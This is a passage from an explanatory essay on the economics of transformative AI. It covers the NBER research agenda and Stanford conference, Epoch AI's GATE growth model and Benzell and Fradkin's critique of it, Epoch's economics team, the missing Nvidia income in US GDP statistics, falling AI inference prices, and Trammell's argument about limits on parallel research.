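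Capital's share of the whole economy could hide a change that begins in one industry, so the white paper cites the finding by Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson that capital's share is rising in AI research. If machines can do that research, they might speed up their own improvement before the national figures change much. But the white paper also cites Acemoglu's argument that automating only the tasks AI is clearly on track to do would have little effect on growth.

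Interest rates are another of the paper's indicators, and Halperin seems likely to have influenced that choice. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. In the simplest textbook case, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the growth rate of their consumption. If impatience is 1% a year, growth of 2% implies an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. Halperin, Mazlish and Chow had used this kind of reasoning in their prize essay to challenge short AI timelines, so the agenda included an argument against the forecasters' views as well as their definitions.

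The agenda includes ideas from forecasting groups, but they don't dominate it. Only five of the 16 questions are about growth or innovation. Most of the others are about income, power, international relations, information and well-being, topics on which the groups had published less.

### The NBER conference and the nine Grand Challenges

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), the final version of the agenda, appeared as an NBER working paper in September 2025 and is organised around nine "Grand Challenges". The 2024 draft had treated the transition to a new economy as a theme across all eight of its headings, and the final version made it the ninth challenge. The example questions below are adapted from the draft.

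| Grand Challenge | Example question |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | What will limit output once labour no longer does? |
| Innovation | How much faster will research go, and what will slow it down? |
| Income distribution | What will happen to wages and employment? |
| Decision-making power | Will a few firms or governments make more of the decisions? |
| Geoeconomics | Which countries will gain, and what can the others do? |
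| Information flows | Will people find it easier or harder to learn what is true? |
| Safety risks | How much growth is worth giving up for a lower risk of catastrophe? |
| Human well-being | How will people find purpose if machines do most work? |
| Transition dynamics | How can institutions change quickly enough without breaking down? |

The same three economists organised a conference at Stanford on 18 and 19 September 2025. Each paper had 20 minutes for presentation, 10 for a discussant and 20 for questions, according to the NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025* (2025). The conference led to a book of 16 chapters, each with published comments.

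In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recount that Brynjolfsson opened by asking the participants to "suspend disbelief" and assume that transformative AI exists. They described it as a "country of geniuses in a data center", Anthropic head Dario Amodei's phrase for millions of AI systems that match or beat the best human minds in nearly every field and work 10 to 100 times as fast.

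Besiroglu had complained that economists would not consider this premise. At Stanford they did, but only because the organisers asked them to. Agrawal and colleagues themselves describe it as a scenario with a probability above zero. The book is therefore weak evidence that its contributors expect transformative AI, and it contains little about when such AI might arrive.

Three of the chapters show how a Grand Challenge can become a research question.

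Ben Jones studied innovation, particularly the research steps that AI can't speed up, such as physical experiments and regulatory approval. Jones concluded that it matters more for AI to cover many tasks than to be brilliant at a few. If a research project has ten steps of a month each and AI does five of them instantly, the project still takes five months, the same as if AI only doubled the speed of every step. This work is directly relevant to forecasts of explosive growth, because Davidson had given little attention to such bottlenecks.

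Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig wrote about decision-making power, revisiting Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners do badly because the knowledge they need is spread among millions of people who cannot easily pass it on. A shopkeeper, for example, knows what regular customers like. They asked what would happen if AI could extract this knowledge and process it in one place. Central decisions might then be better than those of a market, and whoever controlled the AI would gain a great deal of power. That could happen even if growth never reached 30%, so the question matters even to people who find the forecasts far-fetched.

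Chad Jones asked how much to spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from what people already pay to avoid small risks of death. If people value risk reduction at $10 million per life saved, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, more than the average American produces in a year. But spending is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk, and nobody knows how much it would. Jones finds that the best amount to spend is probably above 1% of GDP a year, with a central estimate of about 16%.

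Other chapters are closer to ordinary economics. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre studied which American workers would find it hardest to adapt, and found that many of those most exposed to AI are well placed to change jobs. About 7.2 million workers are both highly exposed and poorly placed to change jobs, mostly in clerical and administrative work. A labour economist could use that result without accepting any predictions about transformative AI.

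### Forecasters and funders at the conference

None of the authors or discussants listed in the book's table of contents appears to have been on the staff of Epoch AI, Forethought, Open Philanthropy or the Forecasting Research Institute. Some staff may have been in the audience, since the NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop* (2025) says only that NBER conferences are by invitation.

Several people on the conference programme worked with the groups as outside reviewers or co-authors, though the groups' own researchers did not present. Neil Thompson, who commented on a chapter about work and growth, had co-written the paper on AI-augmented research. Ben Jones, Chad Jones and Korinek had given feedback on Davidson's 2021 report. Kevin Bryan, a discussant, later joined Halperin and Trammell as a co-author of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of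 AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft also helped fund the conference. Sloan had backed the NBER's work on digital economics from its start, and the NBER had held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017, well before the forecasting groups began recruiting economists. This is good evidence that interest went beyond one donor, but weaker evidence of what Sloan thinks of transformative AI, because the foundation supports a whole programme on digital economics and AI. Microsoft is not a disinterested funder, since it sells AI.

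The Digital Economy Lab has since tried to reach people outside economics. In December 2025 it released 21 essays on transformative AI in a series supported by another Stanford institute and the Project Liberty Institute, according to the latter's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"* (2025). The research agenda came out in November 2026 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists.

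In July 2026 the lab organised an open letter, which hundreds of economists signed along with computer scientists and some executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to the Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say we must act now on AI's economic impact* (2026), the letter warned that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. The signatories thought this possible enough to plan for, whereas the conference organisers ten months earlier had asked economists to assume something similar only for the sake of argument.

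## Epoch AI's first economics hires and the GATE model

By 18 December 2024, Epoch AI was advertising for a "Researcher on the Economics of AI". The advertisement has no date, so Epoch may have posted it well before then. Epoch offered $110,000 to $150,000 a year, depending on experience, and expected two to four "leading reports" a year. The job was remote, and the researcher would report to Tamay Besiroglu, by then Epoch's associate director.

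Epoch gave three examples of projects. The first was an integrated assessment model for AI and automation, which joins a technical process to an economy so that each affects the other. The second was research on the economics of compute, such as how chip makers divide processors among competing AI labs. The third was a study of what rapid automation would do to employment and wages. Work on the first project had already begun, since the advertisement calls it "our" model.

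Applicants needed extensive experience in economic theory and research, familiarity with machine learning, and experience writing reports or papers. They did not need a doctorate, and publications in economics journals were a bonus.

Epoch does not seem to have announced who got the job, and may never have filled it. The closest match is Andrei Potlogea. According to *Mr Andrei Victor Potlogea* from CEPR, a European network of economists, he is a lecturer in economics at the University of Edinburgh, and his 2023 discussion paper on inequality across generations spans labour economics, economic history and growth. He became one of six core contributors to the integrated assessment model, but Epoch has not said on what terms.

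The advertisement welcomed part-time applicants, so a lecturer could have taken the post alongside a university job. But when Potlogea and Anson Ho co-hosted an Epoch AI podcast in autumn 2025, the programme notes described Ho as a researcher at Epoch and Potlogea only as an Edinburgh lecturer. This suggests that Potlogea was more likely an outside co-author, perhaps a paid one, than a member of staff.

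### From investment to compute

Epoch published the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, in March 2025. *GATE* by Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) describes a loop in which investment buys compute, compute and better algorithms automate more tasks, automation raises output, and higher output funds more investment. Davidson's takeoff model had a similar loop. The main difference is that GATE sets the amount of investment by calculating how much is economically worth spending.

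Like Davidson's model, GATE measures AI resources in effective compute. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. At the start of 2025, a dollar's worth of AI chips performs about 10^18 FLOP a year. Research then improves both hardware and software. For software, the equation is:

growth rate of S = θ S^(−φ) R^λ

Here S is software efficiency, R is yearly spending on software research, and θ is a constant. This is the semi-endogenous growth model from the first section, with money in place of researchers. But φ here equals one minus the earlier φ, so a positive value now means that each further percentage gain is harder to find.

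By default, λ is 0.14, φ is 0.32 and software efficiency initially grows 70% a year. Doubling research spending would raise that rate to about 77%, while doubling software efficiency would lower it to about 56%. Research spending therefore has to rise almost fivefold to keep efficiency growing at 70% a year after it doubles. Hardware research has the same λ but a φ of 0.077, so spending has to rise by a little less than half to maintain the growth rate after hardware efficiency doubles. Progress in both slows further as they approach a ceiling, which by default is 10,000 times today's efficiency for software and 100,000 times for hardware.

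Better software immediately improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only new chips. About 30% of the existing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

Buying chips quickly is expensive, because factories, specialised machines and data centres take time to build. GATE represents this with an adjustment cost. If x is the quantity of new chips bought in a year as a share of the existing stock, the equation in the paper implies:

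cost per dollar's worth of chips = [(1 + ax)^χ − 1] / (χax)

The default for a is two years, roughly how long it takes to build a chip factory, and the default for χ is 4. Ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, has a milder adjustment cost. The table uses both formulas.

| Purchases in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Cost per dollar's worth of chips | Cost per dollar's worth of ordinary capital |
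|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.34 | $1.05 |
| 50% | $3.75 | $1.25 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $1.50 |

When the stock of chips is already growing fast, spending 100 times as much in a year buys only three or four times as many new chips. This limits how fast compute can grow, but it doesn't necessarily delay investment. The cost depends on purchases relative to the existing stock, so anyone who expects to need a huge stock later has a reason to start building before the chips earn much.

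### From compute to automated tasks

A larger training run produces an AI system that can do more tasks. GATE also allows for systems that use more computation while working on a problem, as reasoning models do. By default, using up to 100,000 times as much computation at that stage can make up for a training run about 300 times too small. The share of tasks that AI can do is then:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(C₁/C₀)

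C is the size of the largest training run, including this allowance. When C is below C₀, about 10^30.6 FLOP by default, AI can do only a share f₀ of tasks, which is 10% by default. When C is above C₁, which is 10^36.5 FLOP, AI can do all tasks. With these values, each tenfold increase in C between C₀ and C₁ automates another 15% of tasks.

The largest training run at the start of the simulation is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Even with the allowance, it has to grow about 230-fold before automation rises above 10%. Automation could start to rise after about a year if most of the world's AI computing went into training, because the default settings already make 10^28 FLOP a year available for AI, 200 times the largest training run.

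GATE uses the compute left over from training to run "digital workers". The number of workers on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute one worker needs, which ranges from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. All of the initial 10^28 FLOP could run 10 trillion digital workers on the easiest task or only 10,000 on the hardest, compared with a human workforce of 3.6 billion. A task that calls for a training run ten times larger than any so far can still be performed, but it takes 100 times as much compute.

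### From automated tasks to output and investment

GATE's production function is a standard one. With the default settings it is:

Y = A T^0.65 K^0.35

Y is world output, K is ordinary capital and A is the general level of technology. T combines all tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61, so the tasks with the fewest workers limit how much the others add to output. The full equation also has a fixed factor such as land, but its weight is zero by default.

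If automated tasks have as many digital workers as they can use and displaced people move into the remaining tasks, raising the automated share from 10% to 20% raises T by 35%. Output rises by 21%, even if ordinary capital stays the same. If the displaced people stop working instead, output rises by about 12%. By default, GATE has them all move immediately, which is the more optimistic case.

In GATE, an imaginary planner decides each year how to divide output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and how to divide compute between training and digital workers. The planner aims to maximize people's satisfaction from consumption over the long run, discounting future satisfaction at 5% a year. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much compute each task will take to automate and that full automation is coming.

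Users can make the planner less capable. One option makes the planner underestimate research productivity, eightfold by default, to reflect the fact that private firms don't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Another makes the planner unsure whether automation will stall before it is complete.

GATE holds the general level of technology, A, constant, so AI in the model can't speed up medicine, materials science or any other research outside its own hardware and software. Many economists would consider faster research in those fields one of AI's main effects, and leaving it out makes the model's growth estimates too low, other things being equal. Erdil, Potlogea and their co-authors left it out partly because including it would often make growth accelerate without limit, as in Roodman's model, and the planner's calculation would break down.

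### Where the default numbers come from

| Quantity | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to train AI that can do every task | 10^36.5 FLOP | Cotra's 2020 estimate |
| Compute at which automation starts to rise | About 10^30.6 FLOP | Studies of what AI can already do or soon might |
| Share of tasks already automated | 10% | Spending on computing, and a study of past automation |
| Compute for one digital worker on the hardest task | 10^24 FLOP a year | Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain, adjusted upwards |
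| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | Estimates for capital and labour |
| Return to research spending, λ | 0.14 | Progress in one chess program, adjusted for spending |
| Exponent for chip adjustment costs, χ | 4 | Judgement that chip production is hard to expand |

Several of these are guesses, and *GATE* mostly presents them as such. The paper also isn't fully consistent. For example, it gives the ceiling on software efficiency as 10,000 in one place and 100,000 in another.

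The elasticity is a particular problem because GATE uses it to measure how easily one task replaces another, but its value comes from a review of how easily capital replaces labour across the US economy. There is no obvious reason why the two should be equal.

Two of GATE's most important numbers come from Open Philanthropy staff, and Davidson introduced the idea of measuring the gap between the start of automation and its completion. GATE is therefore not independent evidence that AI could automate everything at this level of compute. It adds an estimate of how much an economy would invest if that were true.

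### What the economists contributed

The appendix on contributions suggests that economists had a supporting role in *GATE*. Ege Erdil started the project, built the first prototype and was central to developing the main theoretical ideas. Potlogea refined the economic model and helped with the technical exposition. Besiroglu coordinated the work, Ho helped set the parameters and collected outside comments, and Jaime Sevilla and Matthew Barnett helped with the writing, among other things.

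Potlogea seems to have been the only core contributor with an academic post in economics. Epoch AI lists economics among Erdil's interests, alongside mathematics, statistics and forecasting, and says that Barnett's degree is in computer science. The appendix doesn't credit equations to individual contributors, so it is unclear which refinements were Potlogea's.

A drafting note that somebody forgot to delete describes a conversation in which "Ege" said that this problem differed from the ones economists usually face and needed a different solution method. That method is gradient descent, which engineers also use to train neural networks. A computer starts with a guess at the planner's decisions for 160 years and keeps adjusting them until the result stops improving. At least in this respect, the economist was probably explaining or refining a model that a forecaster had designed.

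Other economists reviewed the work. The acknowledgements list Chad Jones, Anton Korinek, Tyler Cowen and Ben Golub, and the team also received comments at an Oxford workshop on global priorities research. Epoch AI's announcement, *GATE* (2025), credits Golub and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with extensive reviews.

### The default results and the 23% figure

In the main GATE results that Epoch AI announced, investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time, mostly before AI produces much of value. Even with cautious assumptions about research, the world accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, economic growth is roughly 6% to 60% a year, or 2 to 20 times its usual 3%.

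The best-known result, growth of 23% in 2027, comes from the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, who discussed GATE on their podcast soon after its release. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (Benzell and Fradkin, 2025), they attribute the figure to the default version of the model, which Epoch had put online for users to try. The text of the GATE paper gives no growth rate for any year, and the announcement gives only the range.

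The figure is still believable as a description of the model, because it falls within the announced range and the equations can easily produce it. As calculated above, automating another 10% of tasks raises output by about 21%, and a little extra capital would bring that to 23%. Once C has passed the starting point, automating those tasks takes less than a fivefold increase in C, which could happen in 2026 or 2027 if the planner moves enough compute into training. So the figure depends heavily on the planner's freedom to redirect the world's computers and on the assumption that a tenth of the world's work can be automated within about a year.

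Epoch warned against reading such numbers literally. The announcement says that with the default settings, the planner immediately spends 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, on developing AI, which Epoch calls unrealistic. Epoch's guide to the online version adds that the results are not Epoch's forecasts and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general pattern. According to Epoch's Jaime Sevilla, a later forecast to 2040 by Sevilla and Yafah Edelman includes 10% growth, less than half GATE's default for 2027.

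That position is reasonable but not entirely satisfying. Even if nobody should use the model's numbers, its general pattern comes from the same planner that spends $20 trillion in the first year.

### Benzell and Fradkin's criticisms

Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of 2027 growth above 20% at about one in a thousand, both before and after reading the paper. Benzell's main reason is that much of the world's work is physical. Benzell guessed that an AI able to do every desk job tomorrow would cover perhaps a quarter of employment. Nearly all of those jobs would have to be automated within two years to reach 20% growth, and there would be no time to build robots for the rest. Epoch had partly conceded the point in its announcement, writing that AI will probably need equipment such as robots to replace people in every task.

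They also objected to the automation curve, which they described as an S-shape that the team had simply assumed. The curve is actually a straight line on a logarithmic scale, flat at either end, but the objection still applies. When Fradkin changed the setting for the gap between the start and end of automation from 55% to 40%, the jump in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. Fradkin found this suspicious because nobody knows the right value.

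The test may point to a different weakness. By the paper's formula, Fradkin's change raises the compute needed to start automation about 40-fold, yet it delays the date by only a year. This suggests that the early date is due more to the planner's investment than to the curve.

Benzell then chose the most pessimistic settings the online version allowed and still got world growth of 10% by 2030. Benzell argued that a useful model should at least allow for the possibility that AI doesn't transform the economy. The uncertainty option doesn't add that possibility. It makes the planner account for the risk that automation will stall, but in the simulation automation always reaches 100% once there is enough compute.

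They objected that a single elasticity of substitution has to cover every pair of tasks, though Fradkin pointed out that macroeconomists make the same simplification all the time. Benzell had no idea how anyone would measure the elasticity between trimming hedges and driving buses. He advised users to choose a low value, because the few tasks that are hard to replace hold back an economy. At the lowest elasticity the online version allows, about 0.17, moving from 10% to 20% automation raises output by about 10% instead of 21%.

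Benzell's sharpest criticism was of the planner. Real investment comes from competing companies and governments, and several leading labs may spend money training very similar systems. As automation spreads, income also moves from workers to owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers do. About a year earlier, Benzell had told Besiroglu over lunch to let users choose the saving rate. The team kept the planner, so on this point an outside economist's advice had little effect on the model.

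The GATE team used a planner so that it didn't have to guess how competition among AI companies would work. *GATE* acknowledges that, as a result, the model produces no wages, interest rates or other prices. That is a serious gap for a model meant to interest economists. They can't use it to study what happens to workers' pay, although the job advertisement included effects on wages among its projects. Nor can they compare its results with the bond market, as Halperin, Mazlish and Chow did with forecasts of transformative AI.

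The appendix gives two reasons, both indirect, for assuming that 10% of tasks were already automated, so Benzell's criticism that the figure had no basis was unfair. World spending on computing implies about that share under GATE's production function, and a study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found a change of similar size in the tasks people did between 1987 and 2017.

Benzell and Fradkin also thought the model too pessimistic in one way, because it doesn't let AI make factories or warehouses more efficient, or invent anything outside computing. The paper lists this among its limitations, along with scarce training data, tasks that do not exist yet, and regulations that protect some jobs from automation.

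They liked other parts of the model. Benzell had not seen another economics paper distinguish so carefully between training AI systems and running them, and he thought GATE's way of counting digital workers was the best available. Fradkin saw GATE as a bridge between technologists and economists because its assumptions are clear enough to argue about. Benzell agreed, but concluded that it was not yet a practical tool.

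Epoch does not appear to have replied to the podcast directly, but its paper and announcement had already accepted many of the individual points. The remaining disagreement is about how to respond when a model's results look absurd. Benzell suggested that some of the inputs might be wrong, and thought Besiroglu and colleagues had instead taken the results as a reason to prepare for an explosion.

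### The first two years

The simulation begins in 2025, so its early results can now be compared with actual events. Investment has grown very fast. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, or about $40 billion a year. That annual rate is about 90 times the $433 million it spent in all of 2023.

This fits GATE's general prediction that spending on compute rises steeply before the economy benefits much. However, the amounts are far below the default path. It would take 500 companies spending as much as Anthropic to reach $20 trillion a year. One company's spending is a poor measure of world investment, but no plausible total would close the gap.

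There has been no comparable change in growth. The 23% figure is for 2027, so it cannot be checked yet. But in the model, that growth depends on investment beginning in 2025, and actual investment was far below the required scale. Growth of 23% next year would therefore surprise even someone who accepted GATE's account of how automation works.

GATE's default settings are unrealistic mainly because they assume a planner who knows that full automation is coming. Real investors don't know this, can't capture all of automation's benefits, and have to borrow or earn the money first. GATE's optional settings account for the first two differences, and are probably a better starting point than the defaults for projecting the next few years.

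### The departures to Mechanize

Besiroglu and Erdil left Epoch AI in 2025 to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work using AI. Epoch now lists Barnett as a former employee too, so three of GATE's six core contributors have left, including the person who designed most of the model and the person who coordinated it. The economist Epoch had advertised for would have reported to Besiroglu.

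The departures came at a bad time for GATE. In March 2025 the team had promised regular updates, a technical paper on how robust the predictions were, and work with outside researchers on the most important limitations. It had also hoped to build a version with markets and prices, which would have answered some of Benzell's objections. It is unclear how much of this went ahead after the departures, but they must have made it harder, since Erdil knew the model best.

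Epoch remained interested in economics. In the autumn 2025 podcast, Potlogea and Ho interviewed Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, about growth, junior jobs and European regulation. Garicano argued that approvals and slow-moving institutions would delay the gains from AI. Potlogea suggested that he and Garicano agreed sustained explosive growth was "perhaps not that plausible", and asked instead about a growth spurt of five or ten years.

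That is closer to GATE than it may sound. In models like GATE, growth speeds up while machines take over people's tasks and levels off once they do all of them. Potlogea seems to doubt that growth would then stay explosive, as it might if AI also sped up research throughout the economy.

Ho provided most of the continuity on the staff. After helping to set GATE's parameters, Ho wrote about economics with Philip Trammell, Isabel Juniewicz and Daniel Carey, according to Epoch AI's list of publications. None of those three had been on the GATE team.

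## Epoch AI's economics team under Phil Trammell

Trammell first appeared at Epoch AI as a guest on a podcast published on 1 October 2025, in which Anson Ho interviewed him about what economic theory implies for very advanced AI. Epoch AI introduced him as a Stanford economist. In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced him as Epoch's Head of Economics and a research scholar at Stanford.

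He probably joined Epoch that spring. Epoch AI's staff list from about April 2026, *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, does not include him, and his first article for Epoch came out on 9 June. An author's note to his July report lists his Stanford postdoc as a previous job, but an Epoch AI biography describes him as still working at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, now as a research scholar. He therefore seems to have changed posts within the lab, though it is unclear how he divides his time. The biography also calls him a senior researcher, not Head of Economics, so it may be out of date.

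Isabel Juniewicz was at Epoch before Trammell and had already been measuring the AI boom for several months when he arrived. According to Epoch AI, she found in February 2026 that capital spending at five large technology companies was growing 72% a year and had reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. In April, her median estimate was that smugglers had taken AI chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, about a third of the country's total computing power, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

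Daniel Carey, who may have come from the Global Priorities Institute, was not on the April list either. Ho was on the list and had worked on GATE. His biography mentions no training in economics, but in 2026 he wrote about the pay of star AI researchers and, with Trammell, about proposals for distributing wealth once AI can do most work.

David Roodman, who modelled long-run growth at Open Philanthropy, co-wrote an Epoch report in September 2026, most likely as an outside author. He was not on Epoch's April staff list, though he could have joined later, and Coefficient Giving lists him as a senior adviser who challenges the research behind its grants in global health and wellbeing. If he was still at Coefficient Giving, an employee of Epoch's main funder co-wrote one of Epoch's most prominent reports, although his job at the funder was not in AI.

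### Nvidia's income and US growth

US companies invest roughly $400 billion a year in computing equipment, nearly three times as much as in 2023, but this has added little to measured GDP. In Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), Juniewicz, Carey, Trammell and Ho argue that the usual explanation, that companies import most of the equipment, is incomplete because much of the import price is income that Nvidia earns in the United States. They estimate that official figures understated US growth over the previous year by about 0.3 percentage points. Adding this to the latest quarterly growth rate at the time, 1.5%, would raise it by about a fifth.

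Statisticians calculate GDP from the spending side as:

GDP = domestic spending + exports − imports

They subtract imports because domestic spending includes foreign goods. This works as long as they also count Americans' contribution to those goods as an export.

Nvidia designs chips and pays foreign contractors, such as TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. It sells the finished chips abroad to foreign server makers, which sell the servers to American data centre owners. Suppose Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000, and the server maker then charges $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value and the foreign companies $20,000.

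| | What the accounts should contain | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data centre owner | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| US exports | +$30,000 | $0 |
| US imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Contribution to US GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

If the server went to Germany instead, there would be no American purchase or import to record, but the $30,000 export would still be missing.

Juniewicz and her co-authors checked each category where Nvidia's chip exports might appear. Customs records cover goods that cross the US border, but these chips don't cross it when Nvidia sells them. Surveys of intellectual property exports count payments from foreign companies for American designs, but here Nvidia pays TSMC. Nvidia is selling goods, so the income isn't a service export. That leaves "merchanting", which covers goods that a US company buys and resells abroad. It applies only if the goods stay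 in the same condition, but contractors turn the bare silicon into packaged chips before Nvidia sells them. The whole merchanting category is under $1 billion a year, while Nvidia's US pre-tax income was about $120 billion in the year to January 2026.

The income isn't in Taiwan's GDP either, because Taiwan counts only what Nvidia pays its Taiwanese manufacturers. It is therefore also missing from gross world product, the series Roodman extrapolated in 2020.

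Epoch asked the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, to confirm the analysis. The bureau replied that neither customs documents nor other sources provide the necessary information on such sales. This reply is good support for Epoch's account of why the income is missing, but not an endorsement of the 0.3-point estimate.

For that estimate, the team had to use a proxy. They took Nvidia's worldwide operating income, removed one-off charges for unsold chips, and multiplied the result by the share that Nvidia books in the United States. This overstates the figure if some chips enter the country at a price that excludes Nvidia's profit. It also understates the figure somewhat, because operating income excludes some American expenses that belong in GDP. The team doesn't know which error is larger.

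Income missing from GDP distorts measured growth only while the missing amount is increasing. If it rises from $100 billion to $200 billion in a $30 trillion economy, statisticians understate that year's growth by about a third of a percentage point. If it then stays at $200 billion, the next year's growth figure is almost right, even though measured GDP is still about 0.7% too low.

That makes the projection for 2028 much less reliable than the estimate for last year. Epoch calculates that if Nvidia's operating income keeps growing exponentially, the gap could reach almost two percentage points of growth by the end of 2028. For a gap that large, Nvidia's American profits would have to be rising by more than $500 billion a year. Data centre owners would have to keep raising their spending very fast, but Juniewicz found in June that the five largest were on course to spend more than their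 operations brought in.

The income does appear in gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes and in theory equals GDP. But that measure has its own problems, such as missing income that people hide from the tax authorities, and it was 0.9% lower than GDP in early 2026. An error of 0.3% in the level of GDP would therefore not be unusual, but the error in Nvidia's case has grown unusually quickly.

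Few other companies create the same problem. When Apple sells an iPhone in the United States, for example, the import price is only what Apple paid its manufacturer, so Apple's markup stays in GDP. Epoch had an AI agent go through the government's 414 industry categories and spot-checked the results. The agent put the gap at $140 billion for semiconductors and about $4 billion for all other industries combined. Epoch acknowledges that the agent's review is weak evidence for the second figure, but adding the next four largest US chip designers to Epoch's own estimate barely changed the result.

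Economists already knew about the general problem. The report cites earlier studies of manufacturers without factories, and Fortune (2025) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that official GDP included only $45 billion of the $160 billion that AI had added since 2022. Epoch added to this work by following one company's income through the accounts and finding the missing entry. International guidelines from 2025 call for recording such sales as exports. The Bureau of Economic Analysis considered a similar change in 2014 but made no plans to adopt it, partly because critics objected that counting foreign-made goods as US exports would hurt efforts to promote American manufacturing.

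The correction matters to forecasters because they look at GDP, among other measures, for signs of an AI-driven acceleration. But the missing money is the income of a company that sells chips, so adding it back would not show that the company's customers have become more productive.

### The price of a given level of performance

Data centre spending is a poor guide to how much useful AI it buys, since the cost of running AI systems is falling quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, Luke Emberson, an Epoch researcher, and Roodman (2026) measured that fall using five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. They worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years. A model that reasons at length to answer a question therefore counts as more expensive, even if each word it produces is cheap.

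The cost fell by about 47% a quarter on average. That leaves 53% of the original price after one quarter and 0.53⁴, or about 7.9%, after four, which is a 12.7-fold fall in a year. A quarterly fall of 47.3%, which also rounds to 47%, gives the published figure of 13-fold.

The values behind the average vary widely. The table shows results from Roodman and Bye's (2026) summary in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

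| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold |
| Games and puzzles | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| A score that AI has just reached | 66% | 75-fold |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

One example from the fast end of this range involves GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on it at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. That 725-fold fall equals about 80-fold a year, which is close to the rate for scores that AI has just reached and far above the average. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

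They calculate that AI has become cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing did, six times as fast as computing and 54 times as fast as electricity in the century to 1973. These ratios appear to compare continuous rates of decline, so a price falling at a sixth of AI's rate would drop by about 35% a year.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. Their result is not fully independent, since they used some of Epoch's data and one of them, Neil Thompson, advises Epoch.

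Zhu (2026) reached a very different result in *The Price of Intelligence*, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Quality-adjusted prices fell by only about half each year (0.73 log points, compared with 2.56 for a 13-fold fall). The price per completed task stopped falling because newer reasoning models process more text for each task.

Much of the disagreement is probably about what to measure. Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest model that could reach a fixed score, while Zhu built an index for the whole market. A company that always buys the newest model may pay more over time even as last year's performance becomes almost free. Zhu also found that removing benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data changed the index by 0.49 log points a year. Epoch's estimate may be similarly sensitive to its choice of five benchmarks.

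Prices also depend on how much money AI companies are prepared to lose. In a comment on the summary, Nils Lehr asked how the trend would look if the companies' losses were added to their prices. The 13-fold figure can't be put straight into a growth model as a measure of software progress, because it also reflects cheaper chips, changing profit margins and the use of smaller models. It is much better evidence of what users of older capabilities pay than of how fast AI research is advancing.

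### Trammell's limit on parallel research

When AI systems do the research, the growth equation from the first section oddly implies that a large enough workforce would make a year's progress in minutes. If λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, is 0.5, a million times as many researchers find ideas a thousand times as fast, so they make a year's progress in about nine hours.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over.

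The argument starts from the fact that a second team writing the same paper adds almost nothing, whereas a second identical factory doubles output. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do these at the same time and combine the results. Trammell's crucial premise is that the tools available at any moment limit how much research effort can be useful. Better tools, which he calls parallelization technology, can raise this limit. One example is software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

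A simple version of the idea changes the growth equation to:

dA/dt = A^φ × min(L, P)^λ

Here P is the ceiling, and min(L, P) is the smaller of L and P. While researchers are scarce, P makes no difference and the equation is the usual one. Trammell thinks this has generally been true.

Automation could change that. Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling the quality of algorithms (A) doubles the number of AI researchers. If λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.6, each doubling of quality also makes ideas harder to find, so keeping growth steady takes 74% more research effort. In the usual model, effort doubles, which is more than enough, so growth accelerates. If the ceiling is binding and rises by 87% with each doubling, growth still accelerates, but by about half as much each time. If the ceiling rises by only 74%, growth remains exponential and there is no explosion.

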